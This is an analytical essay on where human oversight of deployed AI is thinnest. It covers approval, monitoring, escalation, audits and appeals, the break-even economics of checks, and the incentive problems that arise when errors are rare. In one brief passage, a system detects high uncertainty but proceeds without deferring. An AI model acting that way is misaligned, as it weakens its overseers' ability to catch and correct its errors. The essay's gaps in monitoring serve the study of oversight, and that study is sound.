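# Where human oversight of deployed AI is thinnest and why costs put it there

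## What counts as human oversight and how to tell when it is thin

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what a deployed AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Two companies can both truthfully say that a person is involved, even if those people see very different amounts of what the system does. A programmer can set Claude Code, a software agent from the AI company Anthropic, to wait for approval before it changes a file or runs a command, so the programmer sees each one before it happens. A Waymo driverless taxi contacts remote staff only when its software cannot settle what to do next, so nobody at Waymo sees most of what the taxi does.

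Reviewers must be paid, and work that waits for them is delayed. Every organisation that uses an AI system therefore decides, deliberately or by default, how much of its output people will check. These costs may reduce oversight where it is most needed, since fast or high-volume work can be both dangerous and expensive to supervise. Testing whether this happens requires a definition of "human oversight", because the phrase covers both arrangements that stop most errors and ones that stop almost none.

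### What a human check is

In a human check, a person looks at one AI output or action and has the power to stop, correct or reverse it. A manager reading a monthly error chart doesn't count, nor does a second AI model screening the first model's work, nor does writing rules in advance about what a system may do. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort human involvement by its place in the chain of cause and effect. They call such rule-setting "anticipatory" and treat it as a different kind of control because it shapes the range of permitted decisions rather than acting on any individual decision.

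Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight more broadly. They include developers who watch for a model's gradual decline and compliance officers who enforce regulations and contracts, as well as the people who correct single outputs. They say oversight works if it makes harms less likely and less severe. That test is also useful for the narrower definition, and a person's presence alone does not meet it.

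### The forms of checking, in order of timing

With approval, the system prepares an action and waits for a person to accept it. Baum and Laux compare the approver to a gate, since the process yields no decision without that person. An attentive approver can prevent any error that is visible in the proposal, including an irreversible one. In principle this is the strongest form of oversight, but it is also the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it turning into rubber-stamping as volume rises. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning responsibility in applications built on language models, collects similar warnings about overloaded reviewers and about output so fluent that nothing stands out. Baum and Laux do not count someone who approves everything without judgment as an overseer.

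Under live monitoring, the system acts by default and a person watching it can interrupt, as when an operator follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Baum and Laux compare this role to a switch. A monitor can stop a harm that unfolds over minutes, but not one that happens in a fraction of a second. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which is too fast for anyone to correct. Monitoring also requires people to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people monitoring software agents also need some signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

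In some deployments, the AI system decides when to ask a person for help. Waymo explained in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not continuously monitor vehicles. They answer specific questions from the driving system, which can use or reject the advice. This is a type of escalation, the practice of sending only selected cases to a person, usually because the system is unsure or a rule has been triggered. Escalation saves a great deal of human attention and can prevent errors in situations the system flags as difficult, but it misses the mistakes the system makes confidently. Even an unsure system may not ask for help. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may detect high uncertainty and continue anyway, particularly if its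 designers gave it no explicit way to defer. The person's answer can also be wrong. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Because the car can also reject the advice it gets, remote assistance only just meets the definition of a check.

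In a sampling audit, reviewers examine a random share of outputs after the fact. They may still be able to reverse the errors they find. For outputs outside the sample, the audit provides only an estimate of the error rate, which the organisation can respond to by retraining, reconfiguring or withdrawing the system. Baum and Laux therefore class periodic review as a control on future behaviour, except where a whole batch waits for review before release. Audits are poor at catching rare errors. If 5 in 1,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 will miss all five about 59% of the time.

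Appeal comes last, and the person affected has to start it. According to a 2025 contribution to the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act brings qualified staff into content moderation only at this stage, after an initial decision that software may have made alone. An appeal can restore a deleted post or a refused benefit, but the person will still have gone weeks without it. People also have to know there is something to contest, and the EDPS observed that they might not know an automated system decided their case. If an error favours someone, as when the system pays a false claim, it may never be appealed.

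### Coverage, catch rate and their product

Two numbers describe how much any of these arrangements stops. Coverage is the share of AI outputs or actions that a person checks. The catch rate is the chance that a person who checks a wrong output notices the error and stops it. If reviewers choose what to check at random, then

share of errors caught = coverage × catch rate.

Oversight is thin when reviewers stop only a small share of a system's errors, whether because coverage is low or because the catch rate is low. Suppose a system makes 100 errors. Reviewers with 90% coverage and a 10% catch rate look at 90 of the errors and stop 9. Reviewers with 20% coverage and an 80% catch rate stop 16, nearly twice as many, while checking less than a quarter as much.

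The simple formula does not work for escalation, because the escalated cases are not a random sample. The result depends on the share of *wrong* outputs that reach a person, so coverage alone can overstate or understate how many errors reviewers will stop. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, and a system escalates 5% of its work but 60 of its 100 errors, they can stop 48. A system that makes most of its errors when it is confident might escalate 20% of its work but only 5 of its 100 errors, and the same reviewers would stop 4.

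Researchers usually measure catch rates by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find, and the rates are often low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors, with 29% caught when the AI's rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. That study counted an error as caught when the expert registered disagreement with it, which does not by itself stop the error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that presented each of 1,053 paid testers with one plainly dangerous command, which 143 of them (13.6%) refused.

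A catch rate should also be read alongside the rate of false alarms, which are objections to correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling a real signal from noise, where a reviewer can always catch more errors by objecting more often. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless. The experts in the *EduPanel* study objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

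When reviewers' hours are fixed, checking more outputs also tends to mean catching a smaller share of the errors in them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which leaves under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how the catch rate changes with effort, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model caught none of the planted defects when it had no lookups in the underlying financial statements, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each lookup limit was tested on only 25 defective drafts and the reviewer was not human, so the percentages do not carry over to people. But people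 probably also catch some defects with a brief check and need to do many times the work to catch nearly all of them.

A legal rule that a person must take part sets neither number. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so read literally, it doesn't cover a decision that one inattentive employee took part in. EU guidance from 2018, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, bars firms from "fabricating human involvement" and treats routine acceptance of the machine's result as no involvement. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* goes further and requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. It requires overseers to keep in mind automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, but sets no minimum catch rate.

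For biometric identification, the same article requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person catches 10% of false matches and their misses are independent, the pair catches 19%. If each catches 80%, the pair catches 96%. The misses are unlikely to be independent when both people are looking at the same convincing match, so the real gain is smaller. These requirements are not yet binding. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

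### Stakes and the cost of a check

Stakes are how much harm an error does and how hard it is to undo. They don't depend on how often errors happen, so a system that rarely fails can still have very high stakes. *Article 7* of the EU AI Act has a fairly complete list of factors for judging stakes, written for the European Commission to use when deciding which uses to add to the high-risk category. The factors include the intensity of the harm, the number of people it can reach, whether those people depend on the outcome or are in a weak position relative to the organisation using the system, and whether the result can be easily corrected or reversed. Under the article, damage to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible.

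Companies grade harm too. Anthropic scored incidents with its coding agent from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0, and deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Irreversible company-wide damage, such as leaking all of a firm's source code, scored 10. Like the EU criteria, this scale covers severity and reversibility, but Anthropic's examples mostly describe losses to the business that chose to run the agent, whereas the EU criteria concern people who may have had no say in it. Economists would call the harm that falls on the deciding firm its private loss, and the whole harm, whoever bears it, the social loss.

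The marginal cost of a check is the cost of one more human check, including the reviewer's time and the delay. The time is easy to price, since three minutes from a reviewer who earns $60 an hour cost $3. Delay is harder to price and can matter more. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user who must approve every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away. The cost of those checks therefore includes keeping the programmer there for as long as the agent works. In emergency braking, waiting for approval would defeat the purpose of braking, so a check would not be worthwhile however little the reviewer earned.

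*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that much of the checking of generative AI falls to users, whom chat providers advise to verify important information themselves. Providers' accounts don't include the time users spend on this. Acting on what a check turns up adds burdens beyond the checking itself, such as a halted process or an argument with a superior. Gaube and colleagues list burdens of this sort among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. When they are heavy, a reviewer may see an error and let it pass, which lowers the catch rate.

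### Two versions of the hypothesis

The idea that costs leave the riskiest work with the least supervision can mean two things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. It can mean that higher-stakes fields get less oversight than lower-stakes ones, so that driverless cars, for example, would be checked less than invoice processing. It can also mean that within a single setting, high-stakes tasks get less oversight than routine ones. A hospital could check far more of its AI output than an advertising agency does and still spend most of its reviewers' hours on appointment letters rather than dosages, where the danger lies. That would be evidence against the first claim and for the second.

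Official policy calls for closer oversight where the stakes are higher. The EU AI Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the same to designers, with individual approval for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. If organisations followed both, the share of errors caught would rise with the stakes. The Act has at least one exception. It requires two people to check biometric matches, but this need not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in those fields can lead to someone losing their liberty.

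Thin oversight of high-stakes work can be a reasonable choice. If the system almost never errs, or if reviewers would catch almost none of its errors, extra checks may prevent less harm than the same money spent elsewhere.

### What companies publish

Judging oversight in a given setting requires knowing four things: the marginal cost of a check, the coverage, the catch rate, and how the loss is divided when an error gets through. Outsiders can often estimate the cost from wages and task times, and use contracts and liability law to work out who bears the loss. Companies hold the data on coverage and catch rate and rarely publish it. In 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say.

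The figures are not especially hard to produce. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that EU institutions track their error detection rate and how often staff override the system, audit a fixed share of decision logs (10% is its example), and regularly insert simulated anomalies to see whether operators respond. Inserting anomalies is the most informative of these, because a careful reviewer of a good system and a careless reviewer of a bad one will both override very little, so an override count can't be used to tell them apart. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and there is little outside evidence. According to *LAAF*, independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly taken place under simulated conditions. A company that found a low catch rate among its own reviewers would have little reason to announce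 it unless it was about to replace their approvals with an automated check, as Anthropic was in August 2026.

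## When a human check pays for itself

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to draft payments and must decide whether a person should look at each one before it goes out. Each check has a marginal cost c and brings a benefit only if the payment is wrong and the reviewer catches the error. If the chance of an error is p and the catch rate is d, both of those happen with probability p × d. If an error that gets through costs the firm L, the check saves p × d × L on average, and it pays for itself when

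p × d × L > c.

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, the error rate at which a check saves exactly what it costs:

break-even error rate = c / (d × L).

A firm trying to keep its total costs down should check outputs whose probability of error is above this threshold and release the rest. L includes only the firm's own loss, not all the harm an error causes.

### Two worked cases

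The numbers in these cases are illustrative. A reviewer who earns $35 an hour and spends two minutes on a routine output costs $1.17 per check. Say the system is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If an uncaught error costs $100, the check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $100 = $0.80 on average, so it loses money. If the error costs $200, the check saves $1.60 and pays for itself. The check breaks even when an uncaught error costs about $146.

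A specialist's check, such as an engineer's review of a design, might cost $50 and catch only half of the errors, while an uncaught error costs $50,000. The check pays for itself when the error rate exceeds 50 / (0.5 × 50,000), or 0.2%. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, each $50 check prevents $250 in losses on average.

| Case | Cost of a check | Catch rate | Loss per uncaught error | Break-even error rate |
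|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, smaller loss | $1.17 | 80% | $100 | 1.46% |
| Routine, larger loss | $1.17 | 80% | $200 | 0.73% |
| Specialist | $50 | 50% | $50,000 | 0.20% |

The specialist's check costs about 43 times as much as the routine one and catches a smaller share of the errors. It still pays for itself at a lower error rate, because the loss from each error is at least 250 times as large.

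The simple rule leaves out false alarms, which can change the answer. Suppose the routine reviewer also objects to 5% of the correct outputs, and each mistaken objection causes $10 of rework. That raises the average cost of a check by about $0.50, to $1.66, so the check no longer pays for itself even when an error costs $200.

A firm can also ask whether a more thorough check is worth the extra money. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for deciding this in chains of AI agents that check what they receive from one another. A deeper level of checking is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the loss from the extra errors it catches. The same reasoning works for people. If a second specialist independently catches half of the errors that the first one missed, the second check adds only 25 percentage points to the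 catch rate. It breaks even at an error rate of 0.4%, twice the rate for the first, so between 0.2% and 0.4% it is worth paying for only one specialist.

The checks in that model catch only errors that an agent inherits from earlier steps. If most failures come from the agent's own later work, even a perfect check of its inputs misses most of them. Similarly, a manager's approval of an agent's plan doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

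All of this requires the firm to know p, and a low error rate is expensive to confirm. In the specialist case, a firm would need about 3,000 consecutive checks that find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.2%. At $50 each, those checks would cost $150,000. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), the cost of auditing an AI system grows without limit as its errors become rarer.

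### Deming's rule: inspect everything or nothing

Manufacturers faced this decision long before AI. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for it in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule using k1 for the cost of inspecting one incoming part and k2 for the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part. A factory should inspect no parts if the share that is defective is below k1/k2, and every part if it is above. This is the break-even rule with a catch rate of 100%.

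In Deming's manufacturing example, a company tested every integrated circuit that went into its televisions. Each test cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In his other example, a department store could check the paperwork for a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, which is low by most standards but twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every transaction.

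Checking half the items is never cheapest under Deming's assumptions. If the firm inspects a share q of the items, its cost per item is

q × k1 + (1 − q) × p × k2,

leaving out the cost of replacement parts, which is the same either way. This is a straight line in q, so the lowest cost is at one end, with q equal to 0 or 1. For the same reason, Deming criticised acceptance sampling, the practice of inspecting a few items from a shipment to decide whether to accept all of it. As Baudin (2017) recounts, he called it a waste of money that guaranteed some customers would get defective products. But choosing not to inspect still requires some inspection. SPC for Excel cautions that a factory has to look at enough parts to know that the defect rate is stable, which is the job of a sampling audit.

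Two of Deming's assumptions often fail for AI. He assumed that the factory tests every finished product before shipping and that this test always reveals a bad part, so the loss from skipping an inspection is only the repair bill. A wrong payment or a misleading letter to a patient may never be checked again, so L has to include whatever harm follows. He also assumed that, before inspection, every part is equally likely to be defective. AI systems are much more likely to get some cases wrong than others, and a firm that can tell which can do better by checking those cases than by checking everything or nothing.

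### Chow's rule: check the doubtful cases

C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked out how to use such differences in a 1970 paper on machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. Agrawala reprinted it in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's machine could "reject" a pattern, meaning that it gave no answer and passed the pattern on for special handling, such as another scan or inspection by a person. The best policy is to reject a pattern when the machine's most likely answer has a chance of being wrong above a threshold t, where

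t = (cost of a reject − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

If correct answers cost nothing, t is the cost of a reject divided by the cost of an error. This is c/L, the break-even error rate again, assuming the person checking is always right. Unlike Deming, Chow applied it to each case separately. If a check costs $2 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 2%, so the machine should send a character to a person if its reading has a 5% chance of being wrong and accept the reading if the chance is 1%.

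In *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, Soen (2025) states the modern version, which allows some errors to be worse than others: a system should hand over a case when its expected loss is at least the cost of handing it over. Under this rule, a system may escalate a high-stakes case even when it is fairly confident, because the expected loss from an unlikely but serious error can exceed the cost of a check.

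Chow also showed that each further reduction in errors requires more human checks than the one before. Cases right at the threshold for passing to a person have a probability t of being wrong. When t is 10%, the machine must pass on about ten more cases to remove one more error, and when t is 1%, about a hundred. A firm that wants almost no errors will therefore pay people to check a great many correct answers.

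Chow's rule works only if the system can estimate its own chance of being wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by testing models from four families on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and screening names against a list. It calculated how much of the models' output a person would have to review to keep errors in the final result to 1%. When a model gave no confidence rating, a person would have to review 100% of the output, since they had no way to decide what to skip. When the model had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each item, the share fell to 49%.

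The saving was real, but the error limit held on new cases in only 17 of 20 setups. Ahuja calculated the review shares rather than watching reviewers work, and appears to have assumed that reviewers fix every error they see. Most of the test documents were also synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The confidence ratings were weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged about 0.63, and scored 0.52 for summaries of real financial filings. A firm that used the ratings to choose which of those summaries to check would do little better than choosing at random.

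### Why higher stakes should bring more checking

In both rules, a larger loss makes a check more worthwhile. If L rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the break-even error rate falls to a tenth, and the firm should check many outputs it used to release unchecked. A firm that bears the full loss from its errors therefore has reason to supervise its riskiest work most closely, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. If costs do leave high-stakes work with thin oversight, something besides the loss must change as the stakes rise.

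The error rate might be lower because firms take more care over systems that can do serious damage, in which case fewer checks would be sensible. The catch rate might also be lower, perhaps because reviewers stop paying attention when errors are rare. Or much of the loss might fall on someone other than the firm. The remaining possibility is that consequential work costs more to check, which is the only one of the four that depends on the cost of checking.

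But this explains thin oversight only if the cost of a check rises faster than the loss from an error. If both double, the break-even error rate stays the same. The specialist in the earlier example cost far more than the routine reviewer but was still better value. So the high wages of doctors and engineers are not enough to explain thin oversight.

The argument is stronger when a firm has a fixed number of reviewer hours. It cannot make every check that would pay for itself, so it saves the most money by starting with those that save the most per minute. Suppose a reviewer has one hour left and two kinds of work waiting. Thirty routine outputs take two minutes each, and each check saves $1.60, for a total of $48. One long document takes the whole hour. An error in it would cost $5,000, but with the same 1% error rate and 80% catch rate, checking it saves only $40. The reviewer should spend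 the hour on the routine outputs, even though an error in the long document would cost 25 times as much. Both jobs save more than the reviewer's $35 hourly wage, so the firm would do better still by hiring someone else to read the document. Until it does, the higher-stakes work goes unchecked because it is slow to check. This supports the hypothesis as it applies to tasks within a single workplace, but is only weak evidence about whether one industry supervises its AI less than another.

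### What makes a check expensive

Review time depends heavily on whether an answer is easier to check than to produce. Ahuja argues that where checking takes much less work, as when a model copies figures out of a document, an AI tool is worth using even if a person reviews everything. Where the reviewer has to think through the whole problem again, as in work that relies on judgement, full review removes most of the saving, so the firm must either check less or give up much of its reason for using AI.

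*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) attributes the extra cost of a thorough check to errors that are hard to see, since finding them can mean redoing the calculation, looking for outside evidence or asking an expert.

A reviewer who opens an AI system's finished work also has to learn the details of the case, which someone doing the task would have learned along the way. If the routine reviewer needs ten minutes to read the file before making the two-minute judgement, the check costs $7.00 rather than $1.17. With a loss of $200, the break-even error rate rises from 0.73% to about 4.4%. Asking the model to cite the passage behind each answer reduces this cost, because the reviewer can go straight to the evidence.

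A two-minute check can also delay the next step for hours if no reviewer is free. If each hour of delay costs the business $5, a three-hour wait costs $15, nearly 13 times as much as the reviewer's time. Delay matters most when many later steps depend on the result.

Finally, some answers can be confirmed only by later events. Nobody can know on the day of an investment whether it was a good one. A firm could postpone the decision, which is usually too costly, or ask an expert now, which may be quick and fairly cheap. But the expert will miss many of the errors that time would have revealed. The firm therefore faces either a high c or a low d, and both raise the break-even error rate.

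Several of these costs tend to rise with the stakes. Important decisions often need an expensive specialist, involve long files and have consequences that take years to appear. Three economists have built a model of the whole economy around that delay and the cost of expertise.

### A model of what people can afford to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare what it costs to automate a task with what it costs to verify the result. They expect the cost of automation to keep falling as computing power and data grow. Verification depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly. For a given task, they write

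cost to verify = w(S) × t / S.

S is the reviewer's experience, including the ability to recognise unusual cases. The wage, w(S), depends on S because experienced people earn more. The feedback delay, t, is how long it takes to learn the true outcome. It is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler finds and years for a venture capital investment. The formula includes the whole delay because the reviewer remains responsible for the result in the meantime, even if the check itself takes an hour. It divides by S because an expert can foresee how something will turn out without waiting to see it.

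More experience can raise or lower the cost of a human check. Suppose the feedback delay is four hours. A reviewer with one unit of experience who earns $50 an hour costs $200. One with two units who earns $80 an hour works twice as fast and costs 80 × 4 / 2 = $160. One with four units who earns $240 an hour is the fastest but also the most expensive, at $240. Catalini and colleagues call it "verification cost disease" when experts' wages rise faster than their speed, making verification less affordable as they improve.

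Taken literally, the formula also implies that the firm could avoid the problem by hiring the person who costs $160. The problem is serious only if the task needs the most experienced reviewer or if a shortage of experts raises wages at every level, both of which are plausible in some fields. A hospital, for example, cannot replace a senior radiologist with two trainees if neither would recognise the rare condition. But the formula treats experience as speed and has no separate term for errors that a less experienced person would never catch.

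The verification budget, B, is the most a firm will pay to verify a task. A firm automates a task when automation costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to verify the task when verification costs less than B. These two tests divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Does verification fit the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No |
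| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No |

The authors are most worried about the Runaway Risk Zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms can save money by using AI for these tasks without reliable checks. The zone grows as automation gets cheaper, because more tasks become worth automating while verifying them remains too expensive. The authors also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, because people become experts partly by doing the junior work that AI is taking over. They say simulated practice and better monitoring tools could slow or reverse this.

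In the authors' account, high-stakes expert work ends up in the Runaway Risk Zone when expert wages rise too fast. That result depends on the budget, B. Under the break-even rule, a firm should pay at most p × d × L for a check, so B ought to be larger for tasks where errors cost more. But the model takes the wage and the budget as given and compares every task with the same B. If the budget rose with the stakes, a firm could still afford an expensive check on a dangerous task. The authors also say that liability and insurance can change the budget, and that firms skip verification when it costs more than the part of a failure they would have to pay for. So the model shows how expensive checks could lead to thin oversight of dangerous work, but only with an assumption about who bears the loss.

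The theory also lacks an empirical test. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) still described the research as a working paper in June 2026. The working paper does not measure the cost of verification for any set of tasks or count how many tasks fall into each zone. It notes that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. That fits the theory, but mistakes in those products also usually do little harm, so the pattern does not show whether the products caught on first because they were easy to check or because the stakes were low.

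### When workers decide whether to check

Catalini and colleagues describe firms, but the decision to check often belongs to an employee who has just received an answer from an AI system. Huang and colleagues model this person as choosing between doing a task, delegating it to AI and checking the result, and delegating it without checking. Their measure of whether checking is worthwhile closely resembles the break-even rule:

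chance of an AI error × catch rate × worker's gain from correcting it − effort of checking.

The worker who checks gets the benefit, which is smaller when the task is hard to redo because a worker who finds an error has to fix it. A worker who doesn't check can avoid that work.

The paper's illustrative settings show how far the worker and the employer can disagree. The AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker gets 75% right. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, who counts only 30% of the worker's effort against its own return. A worker who needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand averages 2.0 units after subtracting that effort, but 3.1 by delegating without checking. The same change lowers the employer's average return from 6.75 to 4.9.

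The worker also gains less from checking than the employer does. With these numbers, an extra unit of checking effort benefits the worker only if it raises the catch rate by more than 36 percentage points, while the employer benefits if it raises the rate by more than 5. If redoing the task took 5 units of effort rather than 2.5, the worker would need an improvement of 52 points. Hard tasks can therefore get less checking even when a check takes the same effort.

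The worker's choice also tends to be all or nothing, much like Deming's. In the model, the benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so if any delegation is worthwhile, delegating everything is best. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore lead someone to hand over all of the work. People who are good at finding errors may then produce better work than before, while those who are bad at it may rationally check little and produce worse work. This can happen even if the workers aren't lazy and don't overestimate the AI.

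Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with real data, but their main results are mathematical and assume that workers weigh costs and benefits accurately. In the model, checking becomes more attractive as the worker's own reward for success or penalty for failure increases, so high stakes alone don't discourage it. The problem arises when the task matters a great deal to the employer but little to the person who would check it.

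### Important work that is cheap to check

High-stakes work is not always expensive to check. A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to verify. If it is written in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can test every step against the rules of logic without anyone having to understand the idea behind it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but that statement may be only a few lines at the top of a proof that runs to thousands. The proof's length, difficulty and importance have little effect on the cost of that person's time.

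Tested code is a less complete example. The software that moves money between banks matters a great deal, and a computer can run thousands of tests on a change in minutes. These automated tests catch many errors before a human reviewer sees the code, which leaves the reviewer less to do. But they find only the problems that someone thought to test for. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a program that passes all its tests but has a hidden security weakness in software it depends on.

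The standard that an automated check uses can also be wrong. Ahuja found that the answer key for one of the study's own cases wrongly listed a client as meeting the legal size thresholds for a certain category, when the client's figures were below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. No automated safeguard caught the error, which came to light only because a result looked implausible.

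Ordinary office work also includes important tasks that are quick to check. One of Ahuja's six tasks was to screen the people and companies in a subscription document against a list of 36 entries. Missing a match would be a regulatory incident, but a reviewer can quickly compare a name with the list. Extracting the terms of a fund also has almost no tolerance for error, and a reviewer can look up each figure in the document. Other tasks matter little but take a long time to check. To find out whether a summary of a long report has left anything out, someone has to read the report, even if the summary was only for a reader's curiosity.

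Catalini and colleagues exclude the cheap cases partly by definition. Once a form of verification becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass a test, they count it as part of doing the work. What they still call verification is therefore expensive almost by definition. That is reasonable in a theory about scarce human judgement, but we can't conclude from their model that important work in general is hard to check.

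The cost of a check depends mainly on whether the reviewer can quickly compare the output with something reliable. A company could lose $50 million by sending a payment to the wrong account or buying the wrong business. A clerk can compare the account number with the contract in a minute, but it may take years to find out whether the purchase was a mistake.

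## Why attention costs more as errors become rarer

The break-even rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but it depends on how carefully a reviewer chooses to look. The employer usually can't tell how careful a reviewer was, because when the AI is right, someone who compares a payment with the contract and someone who barely glances at it both click "approve" and get the same correct result.

When an AI system rarely makes errors, a firm needs a long record to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Suppose the system is wrong 0.1% of the time and a careful reviewer catches 80% of its errors. After 1,000 outputs, there is still a 45% chance that this reviewer has caught nothing, just like a colleague who approves everything unread. The firm would need a record of about 3,700 outputs with no errors caught to be fairly sure that a reviewer was careless. If the system were wrong 5% of the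 time, 74 outputs would be enough.

### Paying for correct results

A firm that can't observe attention can pay for results instead. Say a reviewer earns w when the final output is correct and nothing when it is wrong. Careful review costs the reviewer e in effort, and the AI errs with probability ε. A reviewer who approves everything gets paid with probability 1 − ε. A careful reviewer, who catches a share d of the errors, gets paid with probability 1 − ε + εd. Care is worth the effort only if the extra pay, εdw, is at least e, which means

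w ≥ e / (εd).

If e is $1 and d is 0.8, w must be $25 when the AI errs 5% of the time and $1,250 when it errs 0.1% of the time. The firm pays w on almost every item, because nearly all of them end up correct. At the lower error rate, it therefore spends about $1,250 per output to obtain $1 worth of effort. If an uncaught error costs $10,000, a careful look at that error rate prevents $8 of losses on average, which easily justifies spending $1 but not $1,250.

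Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal, they concluded that better AI creates worse incentives for oversight.

More elaborate contracts don't remove the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. This includes contracts based on random spot checks, since the AI will usually have got the checked items right too. With a fixed reward per correct output, pay rises in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the AI's error rate, so it grows fifty-fold as ε falls from 5% to 0.1%. For contracts in general, they prove only that pay must rise at least with the logarithm of 1/ε. If the reviewer is indifferent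 to risk, that minimum slightly more than doubles over the same range. Their proof therefore doesn't rule out a contract that makes the problem much milder.

The result also depends on pay never falling below zero. A reviewer who was fined $1,250 for every missed error would have the same reason to be careful, and the firm could cover both the effort and the occasional fine by paying about $1.25 per output. Few employees would accept such a fine, but a doctor who could lose a licence over a missed error faces a similar penalty. The paradox is therefore most serious for reviewers who have little to lose, or whose mistakes nobody will trace to them.

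Two other models reach similar conclusions about pay. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to prevent shirking. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier. Suppose it cuts the effort of a careless job from $1 to $0.20 and of a careful one from $3 to $2.80. Being careful then takes $2.60 of extra effort instead of $2. If careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds 90% of the time, the reward for success must rise from $20 to $26. In their model, a firm may respond by turning a well-paid job that requires judgement into a low-paid one that doesn't, even when careful work would create more value.

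### Overpay, drop the reviewer or use a worse AI

A firm can pay the high price of keeping the reviewer careful, drop the reviewer and accept the errors, or choose a less reliable AI system that gives the reviewer more errors to find. The less reliable system can be the cheapest choice. Suppose the better system errs 0.5% of the time and the worse one 1%, an uncaught error costs $60,000, and the reviewer is the same as before.

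| Choice | Reviewer's pay per output | Errors that get through | Average loss from errors | Total cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI, careful reviewer | $249.75 | 0.1% | $60 | $309.75 |
| Better AI, no reviewer | $0 | 0.5% | $300 | $300 |
| Worse AI, careful reviewer | $124.75 | 0.2% | $120 | $244.75 |

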